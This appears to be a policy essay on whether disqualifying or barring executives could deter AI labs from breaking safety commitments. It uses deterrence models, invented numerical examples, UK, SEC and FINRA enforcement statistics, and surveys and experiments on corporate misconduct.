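SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is far below what these models require, since a broken safety commitment could cause much more harm than that. The models imply that legislators should increase the company fine before they add a bar. However, *Targeting Employees for Corporate Crime and Forbidding Their Indemnification* (Mullin and Snyder, 2005) shows that personal penalties add deterrence when the company cannot afford a large enough fine. A catastrophe that cost more than a lab's entire value would meet that condition.

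### Indemnity, insurance and pay

A company that profits from misconduct has a reason to shield its managers from the consequences. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) models a company that chooses its manager's share of the profits. In the paper's example, the manager starts with 0.4% and puts 36% of the company's resources into a harmful activity. A fine on the company would reduce that to 26% if the manager's share stayed the same. But the company responds by raising the share to 0.42%, so the harmful activity falls only to 30%.

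A fine on the manager is harder to offset this way. If the fine is twice the manager's normal pay, the company has to raise the manager's share to about 9.3% to restore the incentive to misbehave, which would cost shareholders eleven times as much as the fine. Promising to pay the fine would be much cheaper for the company.

Companies routinely make such promises. Under an indemnity, the company reimburses a director or officer for legal costs, settlements and some penalties, while under directors' and officers' insurance, an insurer pays. *Should Firms be Allowed to Indemnify Their Employees for Sanctions?* (Mullin and Snyder, 2009) cites a 2002 survey in which 98% of American companies with more than 500 shareholders had this insurance. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has agreed to indemnify its directors and executive officers as far as Delaware law permits. Delaware law excludes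 deliberate fraud and knowing violations of the law from insurance cover, but according to Admati and colleagues, the exclusion applies only after a final court judgment, which is rare.

In *Are Securities Class Actions "Supplemental" to SEC Enforcement?*, Correia and Klausner found that when shareholders sued, claiming that a company had misled them, the company and its insurer nearly always paid the settlement, and individual defendants rarely contributed. Chief executives are usually among the defendants and also have great influence over whether the company settles, so they can end the case with the company's and insurer's money. In its own cases, the SEC has sometimes prevented this by making defendants promise not to recover their fines from the company or an insurer.

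No company or insurer can serve out a bar on an executive's behalf, but a company can still pay lawyers to fight it or pay the executive more in advance for taking the risk. Admati and colleagues think that extra pay could partly compensate a manager even for the risk of prison. They accept that prison could deter strongly, but note that governments have often been reluctant to prosecute executives and often failed to convict them.

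### An invented example

Suppose a lab can earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a model without a test it had promised to run. The chief executive owns 2% of the company and so gains $20 million. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes at first that the executive cares only about money and is neutral about risk.

If the company has a 50% chance of paying a $1 million fine, the expected cost is $500,000 for the company and $10,000 for the executive. Neither amount comes close to the gain. The fine would have to exceed $2 billion to deter the company at that probability.

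A fine above $2 billion would also deter the executive, because 2% of the expected loss would exceed $20 million. The small shareholding does not in itself weaken the fine's effect, because an executive who bears only 2% of the fine also receives only 2% of the profit. A company fine deters the executive less when the executive gains something the other shareholders do not. If the executive also received a $10 million bonus for releasing the model on time, the fine would have to exceed $3 billion. An executive who sold the shares before the fine became public could avoid its effect altogether.

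A bar with a probability of 0.5 would deter the executive if the office were worth more than $40 million to them. A personal loss of $40 million would have the same effect on the executive as a $2 billion company fine. If the probability were 0.01, the office would have to be worth more than $2 billion to the executive for the bar to deter them.

| Invented case | Personal gain from the breach | Value of the office needed at probability 0.5 | Value needed at probability 0.01 |
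|---|---|---|---|
| Shares only | $20 million | More than $40 million | More than $2 billion |
| Shares and a $10 million release bonus | $30 million | More than $60 million | More than $3 billion |
| Shares, but the executive must give up the gain if barred | $20 million | More than $20 million | More than $1.98 billion |
| Shares, and the release advances a mission worth $180 million to the executive | $200 million | More than $400 million | More than $20 billion |

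The probability of a bar can easily be low, because somebody has to discover the breach, an authority has to trace it to the executive and decide to seek a bar, and a court has to agree. If each of the four steps had a probability of 0.5, the overall probability would be about 0.06, and the office would have to be worth more than $320 million for a bar to deter the breach. A fine on the company does not require anyone to prove which person made the decision, so it may well be more likely than a bar for the same breach.

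The executive's age also matters. Someone who values the office at $15 million a year and expects to hold it for ten more years has $150 million to lose, ignoring inflation and interest. A 0.5 probability of a lifetime bar would easily deter that person. An executive one year from retirement has only $15 million to lose and would break the commitment. If the case took four years, that executive would retire before the bar began and lose nothing except perhaps reputation.

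The usual UK and SEC bars do not take away the executive's shares, so the barred executive in the example keeps the $20 million. Taking that gain away halves how much the office must be worth to deter the executive if the probability of punishment is 0.5. It makes little difference at 0.01, because the executive would nearly always keep the money. A bar is weaker still against a founder whose shares let them choose the next chief executive, because they lose less by leaving the post.

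An executive who values the mission above money is harder to predict. If the executive believes that this release will do great good, or will keep a less careful rival from getting ahead, the gain from the breach could be far more than $20 million. But the executive also needs the office to pursue that mission, so losing it could hurt much more than losing the salary. A bar may therefore strongly deter someone who expects to make many important decisions in the future, but it will have little effect on someone who thinks that this one release matters more than all the later ones.

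The company might also pay the executive to take the risk. If the executive values the office at $200 million, a 0.5 probability of a bar has an expected cost of $100 million, five times the gain from the shares. The company could close the gap by raising the executive's stake from 2% to just over 10%, but at a lab worth $100 billion, that would mean giving away about $8 billion in shares to earn $1 billion. A cash bonus of slightly more than $80 million for meeting the release date would also close the gap, and the contract would not have to mention the missing test. A regulator that relied on bars would need to look at release bonuses too.

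### How a bar could backfire

An executive bears the whole loss from a bar but receives only a small part of the company's profit, which can make the executive too cautious. Suppose that a properly tested model would earn the lab $100 million, of which the chief executive would receive $2 million. If there is a 2% chance that a court will wrongly impose a bar, and the executive values the office at $200 million, the expected personal loss is $4 million, so the executive would block a lawful and useful release.

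Polinsky and Shavell recognize this danger but would still punish employees in some cases, provided the law penalizes only those who fail to meet a defined standard of care. An employee who meets the standard would then be punished only if the court made a mistake. Courts should make fewer mistakes about a specific commitment, such as running a named test before release, than about a general duty to be safe. Some extra caution may also be desirable if the people who would suffer from an accident have no say in the release.

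Mullin and Snyder think the risk of wrongful penalties is usually a reason to fine only the company. Employees dislike risk more than companies do, so the threat of a wrongful penalty does more harm when it falls on them. Their 2009 model assumes that the company can always afford its fine, which makes the conclusion less persuasive for a potential catastrophe. But their reasoning is a good argument against using bars for minor breaches that an ordinary fine could deter.

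Fear of a bar could also make executives avoid bad news. A chief executive who expects a test to reveal a problem might not ask for the results, or discourage staff from writing down their concerns. Hamdani and Klement argue that very harsh penalties on a professional firm can discourage it from monitoring its members, and a severe personal penalty could have a similar effect. One remedy is to treat deliberate ignorance as misconduct, as the judge did with inadequate supervision in the Barings case. Another is to shorten the bar for an executive who promptly reports a breach.

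Discounts for reporting weaken deterrence by reducing the expected penalty for misconduct. In an example from Admati and colleagues, a company can adopt a compliance program that raises the chance of detection from 40% to 60%, in return for a 40% discount on its fine. The authorities catch the misconduct sooner, but the company engages in more of it beforehand, and total harm rises by about a fifth. Requiring the same program without a discount reduces harm by more than a quarter. If the initial fine is lower, however, the discount reduces harm. It would be safer to require AI labs to keep testing records and report incidents, and to reserve leniency for executives who reveal what those records and reports would have missed.

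Careful people might refuse to run labs if a mistake could end their careers, leaving the jobs to people who worry less. Whether this happens depends on how accurately courts impose bars. Suppose the office is worth $200 million to each of two executives, and the careful one has a 0.1% chance of being barred while the reckless one has a 10% chance. The expected cost is $200,000 for the careful executive and $20 million for the reckless one, which makes the job relatively more attractive to the careful one. If courts could not tell the two apart, the careful executive would have more reason to leave, especially if he or she was also more averse to risk. The present system may already select against careful people. Admati and colleagues note that a company interested only in profit would avoid hiring managers who object morally to harmful business.

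Senior executives may also try to pass the blame to their subordinates. Polinsky and Shavell observe that it can be hard to establish who was responsible within a team, which lowers the probability of punishment for everyone in it. Coffee (2022) thinks executives can be deterred, but the most senior ones are much harder to identify and prosecute. Coffee proposes threatening the company so that it turns in the people responsible. That is less likely to work when the person responsible runs the company. Buell (2024) finds that convictions of senior people at the largest companies are so uncertain that governments should put more effort into preventive regulation.

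AI could make it even harder to assign blame. In *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, Petrin (2026) expects opaque and autonomous systems to push the law toward holding companies responsible, and managers' personal fault to matter only marginally in the long term. This is a serious objection to barring an executive because a model behaved unexpectedly. It applies much less to a broken safety commitment, since a person normally decides to release a model without the promised test. A signed statement of who is responsible for each commitment, like the one British banks must file, would make that person easier to identify. Prosecutors could also offer a junior manager a shorter bar in return for evidence against the chief executive. Mullin and Snyder find that personal penalties help in this way only if the company cannot cancel the offer by promising to cover the penalty. A bar meets this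 condition because a company cannot cover it.

Once an executive is certain to receive a bar, the threat of one no longer deters further misconduct. The executive might skip more tests, destroy evidence or hurry a release before the court order arrives. Adam Rogas, for example, kept forging bank statements after the SEC had begun to investigate. Economists call the need to reserve harsher penalties for worse conduct "marginal deterrence". Arlen and Kraakman mention it as a reason not to impose long prison sentences for relatively minor crimes.

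A similar problem can arise before the first breach. Admati and colleagues analyze a fixed fine for harmful activity above a threshold. In their example, a company stays at a threshold of 15% to avoid the fine. If the government lowers the threshold to 5%, complying costs more than the fine, so the company pays and raises the activity to 36%. An automatic lifetime bar for any broken commitment could likewise lead an executive who can't avoid a minor breach to commit a more serious one. Bars that vary in length, like the UK's 2 to 15 years, reduce this problem, especially if stopping and reporting the breach shortens the bar and concealing it leads to prosecution.

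### Removing the person

Deterrence and incapacitation are separate reasons for penalties (Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials). Becker noted that replacing a fine with imprisonment would reduce the number of offenses at least temporarily, because prisoners cannot commit them. A bar incapacitates a person only for offenses that require the forbidden post. It can stop a former chief executive from ordering a premature release, but not from stealing a model's code.

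Incapacitation can work even on a founder who believes that one release outweighs everything else and whom no realistic bar would deter. But it starts only after the authorities have discovered and proved a breach, so it cannot prevent the first premature release or any catastrophe that release causes.

A bar prevents later harm in this way only if the executive's own choices affect safety and the successor makes better ones. Suppose the barred executive would have skipped promised tests for three of the next ten AI models. If the successor skips one, the bar prevents two breaches. If investors, bonuses and competition lead the successor to skip three as well, it prevents none. Admati and colleagues' model points toward the second result, because the company sets the manager's incentives and a replacement would face the same ones.

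That model probably understates the importance of a founder who controls the board and sets the company's priorities. Removing the founder could change how the lab treats its commitments, provided the founder does not choose the successor. But the change could be for the worse. A chief executive who broke one commitment might still be more careful than anyone the board would appoint instead, and a bar would then increase the risk even if it deterred the heads of other labs.

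## How often bars are imposed and obeyed

Becker's formula depends on p, the probability that a penalty follows a breach. Nobody can observe p directly, because nobody knows how many breaches go undetected. But regulators publish how many people they bar, and some also publish how many investigations they open or close.

The British figures below come from the Insolvency Service (2026). The SEC figures come from its release on fiscal 2025, which the CLS Blue Sky Blog at Columbia Law School reproduces. FINRA's *Key Statistics* gives the number of bars and expulsions in the brokerage business, and a FINRA industry report (2026) gives the number of brokers.

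| | UK disqualification | SEC officer-and-director bar | FINRA bar | FINRA expulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Year to March 2026 | Year to September 2025 | 2024 | 2024 |
| Number | 1,153 people | 119 people | 182 people | 4 firms |
| Year before | 1,037 | 124 | 178 | 5 |
| Population | No count of directors | No count of executives | 634,498 registered brokers | About 3,300 firms |
| Yearly rate | Unknown | Unknown | About 1 in 3,500 | About 1 in 800 |

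### Who gets disqualified in the UK

The 1,153 British bans had a mean length of 8.1 years, and about a fifth were for more than ten years. The Insolvency Service's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) shows that the yearly total rose from 942 in 2022–23 to 1,222, then fell to 1,037 before the latest rise.

Most of these cases concern fraud by directors who lied to get cheap, government-backed business loans during the pandemic or misused the money.

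| Type of case, 2025–26 | Bans | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Failed or dissolved company, with an allegation about Covid support | 773 | 67% |
| Failed or dissolved company, other allegations only | 271 | 24% |
| Conviction or public interest (sections 2 and 8) | 109 | 9% |

The Covid bans averaged 9.4 years. Given the overall mean of 8.1, the other 380 bans must have averaged about 5.5, so the overall mean overstates the ban a director in an ordinary case can expect. The Covid share has stayed high, at 64 of 102 bans in April 2026 (Insolvency Service, 2026).

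Covid cases may be so common partly because they are relatively easy to prove. A director who overstated the company's turnover on a loan application left a false statement that investigators can check against the accounts. A signed statement that a lab had completed a safety test would give investigators similar evidence. Proving that a director supervised the testing badly would take much more work.

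The annual report also lists 107 bans for directors whose companies employed illegal workers, and 87 over abusive "phoenix" companies, whose owners leave debts behind in one company and carry on through another. The illegal-worker cases matter more for AI, because they show that directors can be banned over breaches of a law that isn't meant to protect creditors or investors. But the Home Office enforces that law, and some of the disqualification cases followed its investigations. No British agency enforces AI safety commitments in this way.

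These counts are of little use for studying particular industries. The Insolvency Service's *FOI008* (2026) breaks down section 6 bans by sector, but directors choose the sector codes for their own companies and nobody verifies them. The codes are also broad. An AI lab would probably be grouped with publishers and telephone companies under information and communication.

The main tables do not record company size either, but they show that at most 109 of the 1,153 bans could have involved a company, large or small, that was still solvent and trading. The other 1,044 were under section 6, which applies only after a company has failed or dissolved. The true number is probably much lower than 109, because section 2 also covers crimes at failed companies. The tables do not give separate totals for sections 2 and 8. They also exclude competition disqualifications, which other authorities obtain,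 and bans that follow convictions in which the Insolvency Service had no significant part.

Most of the businesses were probably small. In 2025–26, the agency obtained 125 compensation orders and undertakings, averaging about £36,000 each, which it describes as recovering money lost to Covid fraud. In one of its featured cases outside the Covid schemes, a wedding entertainment company took £43,590 from 43 customers after its directors had decided to close it. Both directors were banned for eight years. The deputy chairman of Barings was banned for only four after a loss of £827 million, because the judge had found him incompetent but not dishonest. The length of a ban is therefore a poor measure of how much harm the director's company did.

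### Where British cases drop out

A ban is likely once the Insolvency Service has investigated a failed company. The agency concluded 1,148 civil disqualification investigations in 2025–26, and there were 1,044 section 6 bans that year. That is about nine bans for every ten investigations, though one investigation can lead to several bans or none, and a ban may come in a later year than the investigation. The agency selected 2,235 companies for investigation during the year, about twice as many as it finished investigating, so a case may be more likely to drop out before a full investigation than after one.

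Compulsory reports on directors of failed companies give the agency a steady supply of cases to choose from, but it has no such supply for solvent companies. It concluded 185 investigations of live companies in 2025–26, and courts wound up 52 companies in the public interest after such investigations. An agency would need to hear of a problem from a complainant, a whistleblower or another regulator before it could disqualify the head of a solvent lab.

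### SEC bars

The SEC obtained 119 officer-and-director bars in fiscal 2025, down from 124 the year before, according to Cooley's *SEC announces FY2025 enforcement results emphasizing focus on fraud* (2026). The agency filed 456 enforcement actions that year, but dividing bars by actions does not give the share of actions that led to a bar, because one action can produce bars for several people and a bar may end a case that began years earlier. The 456 actions also include 84 against companies that were late with their filings, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2026) reports, and 69 proceedings to keep people out of parts of the securities industry after a conviction or another order.

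The remaining 303 were new, standalone cases, and about two-thirds of them charged at least one individual. In the same year, the SEC closed 1,095 matters without bringing an action. If these totals are typical, about one in five of its investigations leads to a case, and fewer lead to a bar. The SEC therefore drops a far larger share of its investigations than the Insolvency Service does, although the two agencies may require different amounts of evidence to open an investigation.

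Many SEC defendants have little in common with heads of large listed companies. The fiscal 2025 release features people accused of running Ponzi schemes, which pay earlier investors with later investors' money, and the founder of Nate, a private company accused of raising more than $42 million with false claims about its use of AI. The release does not give the number of bars at large companies. A rate per public-company executive would therefore be misleading even if someone counted the executives, because many of the people barred never held such a post.

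The SEC has since brought fewer enforcement actions. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports 348 in fiscal 2026, of which 235 were standalone. The firm's table of main results omits officer-and-director bars, and the number of bars does not closely track the number of actions. Between fiscal 2024 and 2025, actions fell by 22% but bars by only 4%. In fiscal 2026, two-thirds of standalone cases again charged an individual.

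Cases against public companies fell much more steeply. *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (Randall, 2026) reports a 71% drop in fiscal 2026, citing research by the consultancy Cornerstone. This drop matters more to Anthropic and Google than the decline in total cases. An executive can be charged even when the company is not, but an agency that seldom investigates public companies is less likely to discover what their executives did.

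### Bars per broker

FINRA is the only one of the three authorities with a reliable count of the people it could bar. Its 182 bars in 2024 were about one for every 3,500 registered brokers. At that rate, a broker with a 30-year career would have slightly less than a 1% chance of being barred. Bars were more common in 2021, when FINRA barred 269 people, or about one in 2,300.

Even this rate is approximate, because FINRA can bar people who are not registered brokers, including some who have left the industry. The published total also does not separate bars for refusing to answer questions from bars for fraud or other misconduct.

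FINRA expels firms more often than it bars brokers, relative to their numbers. The average firm had 197 brokers in 2024, which implies about 3,300 firms, and FINRA expelled four of them. But the median firm had 12 brokers, so the typical member is far smaller than a frontier lab. FINRA expelled 19 firms from 2020 to 2024, but its table does not give their sizes.

FINRA's disciplinary cases fell from 552 in 2024 to 431 in 2025, according to a count by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland reported in ThinkAdvisor (2026). FINRA's own total for 2024 was 730, but that includes minor violations and cases it handled for stock exchanges. Actions against small firms rose by 27% to 103 in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire*. Neither 2025 count shows how many people FINRA barred, and the number of cases is not a safe basis for a guess, since FINRA's disciplinary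 actions rose by 20% from 2023 to 2024 while its bars rose by only 2%.

### Why a low rate does not mean a low risk

The rate of one bar per 3,500 brokers understates the p in Becker's formula, because most brokers have presumably done nothing that deserves a bar. Suppose that 1% of brokers, or about 6,300 people, committed an offense that did deserve one in 2024. With 182 bars imposed, each offender would have had roughly a 3% chance of being caught and barred. If only 0.1% of brokers committed such an offense, the chance would have been about 29%. The number of bars alone therefore can't show whether enforcement is weak and misconduct common, or enforcement is fairly strong and misconduct rare.

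The problem is worse for frontier labs because there are few of them. If the industry had 100 senior leaders and one in 3,500 received a bar each year, the first bar would come after 35 years on average. A regulator would learn almost nothing about whether the threat worked from a decade without a bar. It could learn more by recording every known breach of a safety commitment and how often an investigation and a bar followed.

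A change in the number of bars is also hard to interpret, since it may reflect a change in the enforcer. The SEC has lost hundreds of enforcement employees in two years, according to Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division*. Brattle's *First Half of FY26 SEC Enforcement Activity* (2026) counted only 92 actions in that half-year, and lists a government shutdown and a change of enforcement director among the likely causes. The SEC's leaders also say they don't measure success by the number of cases. These factors explain the recent fall better than a sudden drop in corporate misconduct would.

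Cases can also move from one enforcer to another. While FINRA's cases fell in 2025, American state regulators brought 143 actions naming brokerage firms, 66% more than in 2024 (Randall, 2026, *SEC and state regulators tighten grip on fraud in fiscal 2026*). In Britain, the government has promised the Insolvency Service £25 million over five years for 50 more staff to pursue phoenix companies and other misconduct by directors. Bans on directors over phoenix companies will probably rise as a result, even if the misconduct becomes less common.

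### Do barred people obey?

There is even less official data on whether people obey their bars. The Insolvency Service's tables do not separate convictions for breaking a disqualification from other convictions. The agency's investigations led to 77 convictions of all kinds in 2025–26, including 31 over Covid fraud.

The agency has obtained about 1,100 bans a year since 2022. If bans in earlier years were similar in number and length, around 9,000 people are disqualified at any one time. Even if all 77 convictions were for breaking a ban, fewer than 1% of disqualified people would have been convicted of it that year. This is only a rough upper limit, because other prosecutors can also bring such cases. The figures are also consistent with many people breaking their bans, if few are caught.

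Disqualified people who still run companies can be hard to catch because the company register does not reliably show who runs a company. In an operation called Hammerhead, British authorities identified about 41,000 companies with suspected links to organized crime, some 10,000 of them registered at a single flat. A disqualified person could run such a company under someone else's name. To find out how often this happens, an auditor would have to trace a sample of disqualified people and establish who actually runs the businesses connected to them. The agency's enforcement tables report no such check.

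The agency does report on compliance with one kind of ban. Since April 2025, some people under British sanctions have been barred from acting as directors without a license. The agency has received no reports of breaches. In the first year, it received six license applications and granted two. But the scheme is new, and the lack of reports is weak evidence of compliance if nobody is checking for breaches.

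FINRA's registration checks make an open breach difficult, but they cannot detect someone who raises money outside a registered firm. FINRA's key statistics also do not include breaches of its bars. In April 2025, a federal court ruled against Marshall Melton, whom the SEC describes as a recidivist. Melton had raised money for a supposed real-estate project and spent it on other things, including personal expenses. The court held that he should have told investors about his disciplinary history. His case shows that a disciplined person can raise money from investors again, but a case found through enforcement does not show how many others do so undetected.

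The head of a frontier lab would find it much harder than a small-company director to take a forbidden post in secret. Listed companies publish the names of directors and senior executives, and journalists follow the labs closely. A barred founder is more likely to breach the ban informally, by continuing to advise friends on the board about which models to release. Such advice could breach a British disqualification, as it did in *Campbell*, but under an SEC bar investigators would have to show that a permitted lesser job was a cover for an officer's role.

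## What executives say would deter them

Researchers have tried to learn how many people follow the rules because they fear disqualification, which counts of disqualifications cannot show. They ask managers what influences them, or describe a tempting situation and ask what they would do. Most of these surveys concern British competition law, under which a court can disqualify a director whose company has fixed prices.

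### How companies and lawyers ranked the penalties

In 2007, the accountancy firm Deloitte studied deterrence for the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), then Britain's competition authority. Deloitte conducted 30 interviews and then telephoned 234 senior competition lawyers and 202 companies, according to a literature review by the OFT's successor, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), *The deterrent effect of competition authorities' work* (2017). Stephan (2011), in *Disqualification Orders for Directors Involved in Cartels*, gives the companies' ranking of what motivated them to comply:

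1. criminal penalties
2. disqualification of directors
3. adverse publicity
4. fines
5. private lawsuits for damages

The companies ranked the two penalties that fall on individuals above fines and damages. According to Stephan, the lawyers ranked fines second, ahead of disqualification. The CMA's review says that both companies and lawyers ranked disqualification second. Stephan's account is probably more reliable on this point because it cites the table of lawyers' answers.

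Stephan suggests that companies ranked fines lower because most large firms can absorb them as a cost. The lawyers may also have known that disqualification was an empty threat. In 2002, Parliament had given courts the power to disqualify directors over competition breaches, but nobody had been disqualified under it by the time of the survey.

A ranking does not show how much more one penalty deters than another, or whether respondents considered how likely each penalty was. A manager may fear prison most but think it so unlikely that a fine has more influence on everyday decisions. The CMA's review treats the answers as predictions of what disqualification could do, and reports that there was no known evidence on how far it had actually deterred breaches of competition law.

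Directors also had an easy way to avoid the penalty. The OFT promised not to seek to disqualify a company's current directors if the company received leniency for cooperating, even if another cartel member had confessed first. Stephan objects that directors could fix prices knowing they would avoid disqualification if they cooperated once caught, and would give full protection only to the first company to confess, with shorter bans for cooperative directors of the others.

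When the Office of Fair Trading (OFT) proposed using disqualification more often, the Institute of Directors replied that the penalty did not deter and would fall hardest on small businesses. The institute represents the people who would face the penalty, so it had an interest in the answer. But its doubts fit what directors told other researchers about disqualification after insolvency.

### Why the later surveys are hard to compare

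*The impact of competition interventions on compliance and deterrence* (2011), a follow-up the OFT commissioned from London Economics, surveyed more than 500 large companies, 300 smaller ones and a small group of specialist legal advisers. The companies considered reputational damage and criminal sanctions the most important deterrents, with fines close behind. Reputational damage and fines both ranked higher than in 2007, although the two surveys did not cover the same companies.

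Both studies also estimated how much misconduct the law prevented. According to The Lawyer's *OFT chief claims newly found credibility*, Deloitte concluded that each OFT investigation deterred at least five other anticompetitive deals. London Economics estimated that each cartel case deterred 28 potential cartels. These figures cover competition enforcement as a whole, so they do not measure the effect of a personal bar alone.

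Survey results also depend heavily on who answers. The lawyers Deloitte surveyed reported that companies abandoned or changed at least five mergers on competition grounds for each one that the authorities blocked or modified. But the companies said they had taken outside legal advice in only a quarter of such decisions, which implies a ratio closer to 20. Lawyers cannot report on plans that clients drop before calling them, and a survey of AI labs' outside counsel would miss such decisions too.

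*Business Perceptions Survey 2026* (Hinde, Hollingsworth and colleagues, 2026) is the newest survey. Between January and April 2026, it asked senior decision-makers at 540 private companies to rate five deterrents against breaches of competition or consumer law, including disqualification but not prison. Between 80% and 87% called each deterrent important. Court action for damages came first, although private damages had come last in Deloitte's ranking.

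These ratings show little about which penalty works best, because respondents could call every penalty important. At least 80% called even warning letters important. Deloitte's method is more informative on this question because it made respondents rank the penalties. Damages may also have placed higher because of the wording, since the 2026 question combined court action and legal proceedings in one option.

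The sample of 540 companies also has problems. The interviewers called more than 36,000 numbers and had hoped for 1,200 interviews, but the response rate was 2.25%. Weighting made the sample resemble British companies in size, sector and region, but it could not correct for any difference in attitude between those who agreed to talk and everyone else. Only 3% of the companies reported turnover above £5 million, and only three companies had been in contact with the CMA in the previous two years.

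About 85% of respondents agreed that knowing they were doing the "right thing" encouraged them to comply, while 55% called the risk of enforcement a significant motive. People like to describe themselves as principled, so the gap probably exaggerates the role of conscience. But 86% also said they would change their practices if the CMA contacted them with concerns. If so, a regulator that learned of problems in time could correct many companies without punishing anyone.

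### Penalties that directors do not know about

A penalty cannot deter someone who has never heard of it. IFF Research interviewed 1,201 businesses in 2014 for *UK businesses' understanding of competition law*. A fifth had never heard of competition law, according to Clifford Chance's *20% of UK businesses have never heard of competition law* (2015). A 2018 survey of 1,200 businesses found only a slight improvement, according to Simmons & Simmons' *CMA Competition Law Survey 2018* (2018).

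Knowledge of disqualification has improved but is still far from complete. In the survey by Hinde and colleagues, 28% of respondents were unsure whether a director could be disqualified for breaching competition law. Of respondents at companies with at least ten employees, 80% answered correctly, compared with 67% at smaller companies.

In the 1990s, many directors also knew little about disqualification after insolvency, the most common kind. The National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, examined the system in 1993. More than half of the directors it surveyed were unaware of the disqualification procedures, and 61% of insolvency practitioners said the procedures did not deter unfit conduct, according to The Independent's *Get tough on insolvency*. Stephan reports that 58% of directors in the same audit had heard of the Act. The two figures may be compatible, since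 directors could have known the law existed without knowing how it worked.

The practitioners had reason to be skeptical. Since the 1986 Act took effect, investigators had found signs of unfit conduct in about 28,000 insolvencies, but the government had applied for only about 3,000 disqualifications. The auditors estimated that up to half of the directors who should have faced proceedings in the public interest did not.

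Ignorance would be a much smaller problem at frontier labs, because their few dozen leaders have expensive lawyers and would learn of a new personal penalty immediately. The British awareness figures help explain why disqualification may deter small-company directors poorly, but they are not a reason to expect the same at a lab.

### Directors who doubted that they would be caught

In the late 1990s, the law lecturer Andrew Hicks surveyed insolvency practitioners and people who had already been disqualified. In *Disqualifying the unqualified*, his 1999 summary of the results, Hicks calls the deterrent effect weak. The answers suggested that many people broke their bans and saw little risk of being caught. Most of those disqualified had run their own small businesses and could usually find other work or trade again in their own names, without a company.

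Hicks's questionnaire went to disqualified people, so it missed any directors who had behaved well for fear of a ban. That makes it a poor measure of deterrence, but much better evidence of how a ban affects someone's life. Hicks found that career executives and members of professions had far more reputation and status to lose, and expected them to respond more to the threat.

The heads of frontier labs resemble both Hicks's career executives and the owner-managers. Like career executives, they have public reputations and posts that would be almost impossible to replace. But several founded their companies, and they could start another or live on their wealth, much as an owner-manager might fall back on self-employment. Hicks's distinction suggests that disqualification would worry a lab's hired executives, such as its head of safety or chief operating officer, more reliably than its founder.

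The Northern Ireland Audit Office's *Insolvency and the Conduct of Directors*, published in the mid-2000s, drew on a survey of 200 directors about a disqualification law much like Great Britain's. The survey avoids Hicks's sampling problem because it covered ordinary directors. 78% agreed that the law offered a deterrent against unfit conduct, but many of the same people also agreed with statements that suggest otherwise.

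| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| The law has little effect on how directors do business | 56% | 34% |
| The chance of getting caught is too small for the law to work | 57% | 28% |
| Enforcement is too weak to stop disqualified directors from carrying on | 59% | 17% |
| The penalties are severe enough to deter | 38% | 38% |

Some respondents may simply have agreed with whatever the interviewer read out, a common problem with questions of this kind. But the answers are also consistent with a belief that disqualification would deter if it were likely. Directors were evenly divided on whether the penalty (f in Becker's formula) was severe enough, while twice as many agreed as disagreed that the chance of being caught (p) was too small.

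The executives were right that disqualification was unlikely overall, but they may have misjudged their risk after a failure. Northern Ireland had about 155,000 directorships, and only 242 directors were disqualified or gave undertakings between 1991 and 2005, or roughly one a year for every 9,000 directorships. However, the Northern Ireland Audit Office calculated that the authorities went to court in 28% of the cases where unfit conduct had been reported.

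Insolvency practitioners were even more sceptical. All who responded thought that directors could avoid disqualification, and one wrote that "only the foolish get caught". Directors could lose their records, delay their answers, produce a medical certificate or have a relative front a new company. But only 23 of the 48 practitioners replied, and they saw the directors of failed companies, not those whom the threat of disqualification had deterred from misconduct.

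### Experiments with invented situations

An experiment can test a specific penalty more directly than an opinion survey can. In a typical design, respondents read about a manager who could gain by breaking the law, then estimate how likely they would be to break it in the manager's place. The researchers vary details of the story at random so that they can attribute differences in the answers to those details.

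The criminologist Sally Simpson has used this method for decades. In *Sanction Threats and Appeals to Morality* (1996), Raymond Paternoster and Simpson gave a group of mostly business students stories about price-fixing, bribery, falsified sales figures and illegal pollution. The stories varied in details such as pressure from superiors, the benefits of the offense and the company's own measures against misconduct. Respondents also judged how wrong the act was and what consequences they would expect.

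People who considered an act seriously wrong were unlikely to say they would commit it, and what they expected to gain or lose hardly affected their answers. Among those with weaker moral objections, the threat of legal penalties reduced the stated likelihood of offending, as did informal consequences such as the disapproval of colleagues and family. Conditions inside the company also affected people's answers.

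These findings suggest that a bar would mainly influence lab executives who see skipping a promised test as a technicality, because those who already see it as a betrayal of the public don't need the threat. But the managers in the stories mostly stood to gain money or advancement for themselves or their companies. The experiment did not cover people who think breaking the rule is right, such as a founder who believes an early release will save lives.

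The random design also supports some of the conclusions better than others. The researchers could randomly assign a story in which a superior ordered the offense, but not a respondent's own estimate of the chance of punishment. People who expect punishment may differ in other ways, such as being more cautious in general, and that caution could explain why they say they would obey the law.

In *Why Managers Fail to Do the Right Thing* (2007), N. Craig Smith, Simpson and Chun-Yao Huang tested similar ideas on American managers. The managers' ethical judgment of an act directly affected how likely they said they were to commit it. So did the consequences they expected if others learned of their part in it, even without a formal penalty. The threat of legal action had no direct effect, but it seemed to work indirectly by changing that judgment and those expectations.

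That indirect effect fits Arlen and Kornhauser's account of how people excuse misconduct. It also suggests that disqualification would add less deterrence at a lab whose staff would already condemn a skipped test and make it public.

Simpson and several colleagues applied the method to pollution in *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies* (2013). They compared legal threats with companies' own compliance systems and found some support for both. Pollution is a closer match to AI safety than price-fixing is, because a manager who skips an expensive precaution puts outsiders at risk and may get away with it if nothing goes wrong. Price-fixing requires a deliberate and usually secret agreement with a competitor, whereas a lab can miss a promised test through haste or poor supervision.

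The method's main weakness is that respondents face no consequences for the intentions they state. A student who reports a 10% chance that they would break the law has no bonus at stake, no rival about to release a product and no board demanding an answer. Respondents may also hide their willingness to offend, even in an anonymous questionnaire. Using real managers solves only part of the problem. For an online experiment on cartels, London Economics (2012) recruited 93 people who ran companies or were responsible for compliance, but they had volunteered from a larger survey and made three choices in about six minutes.

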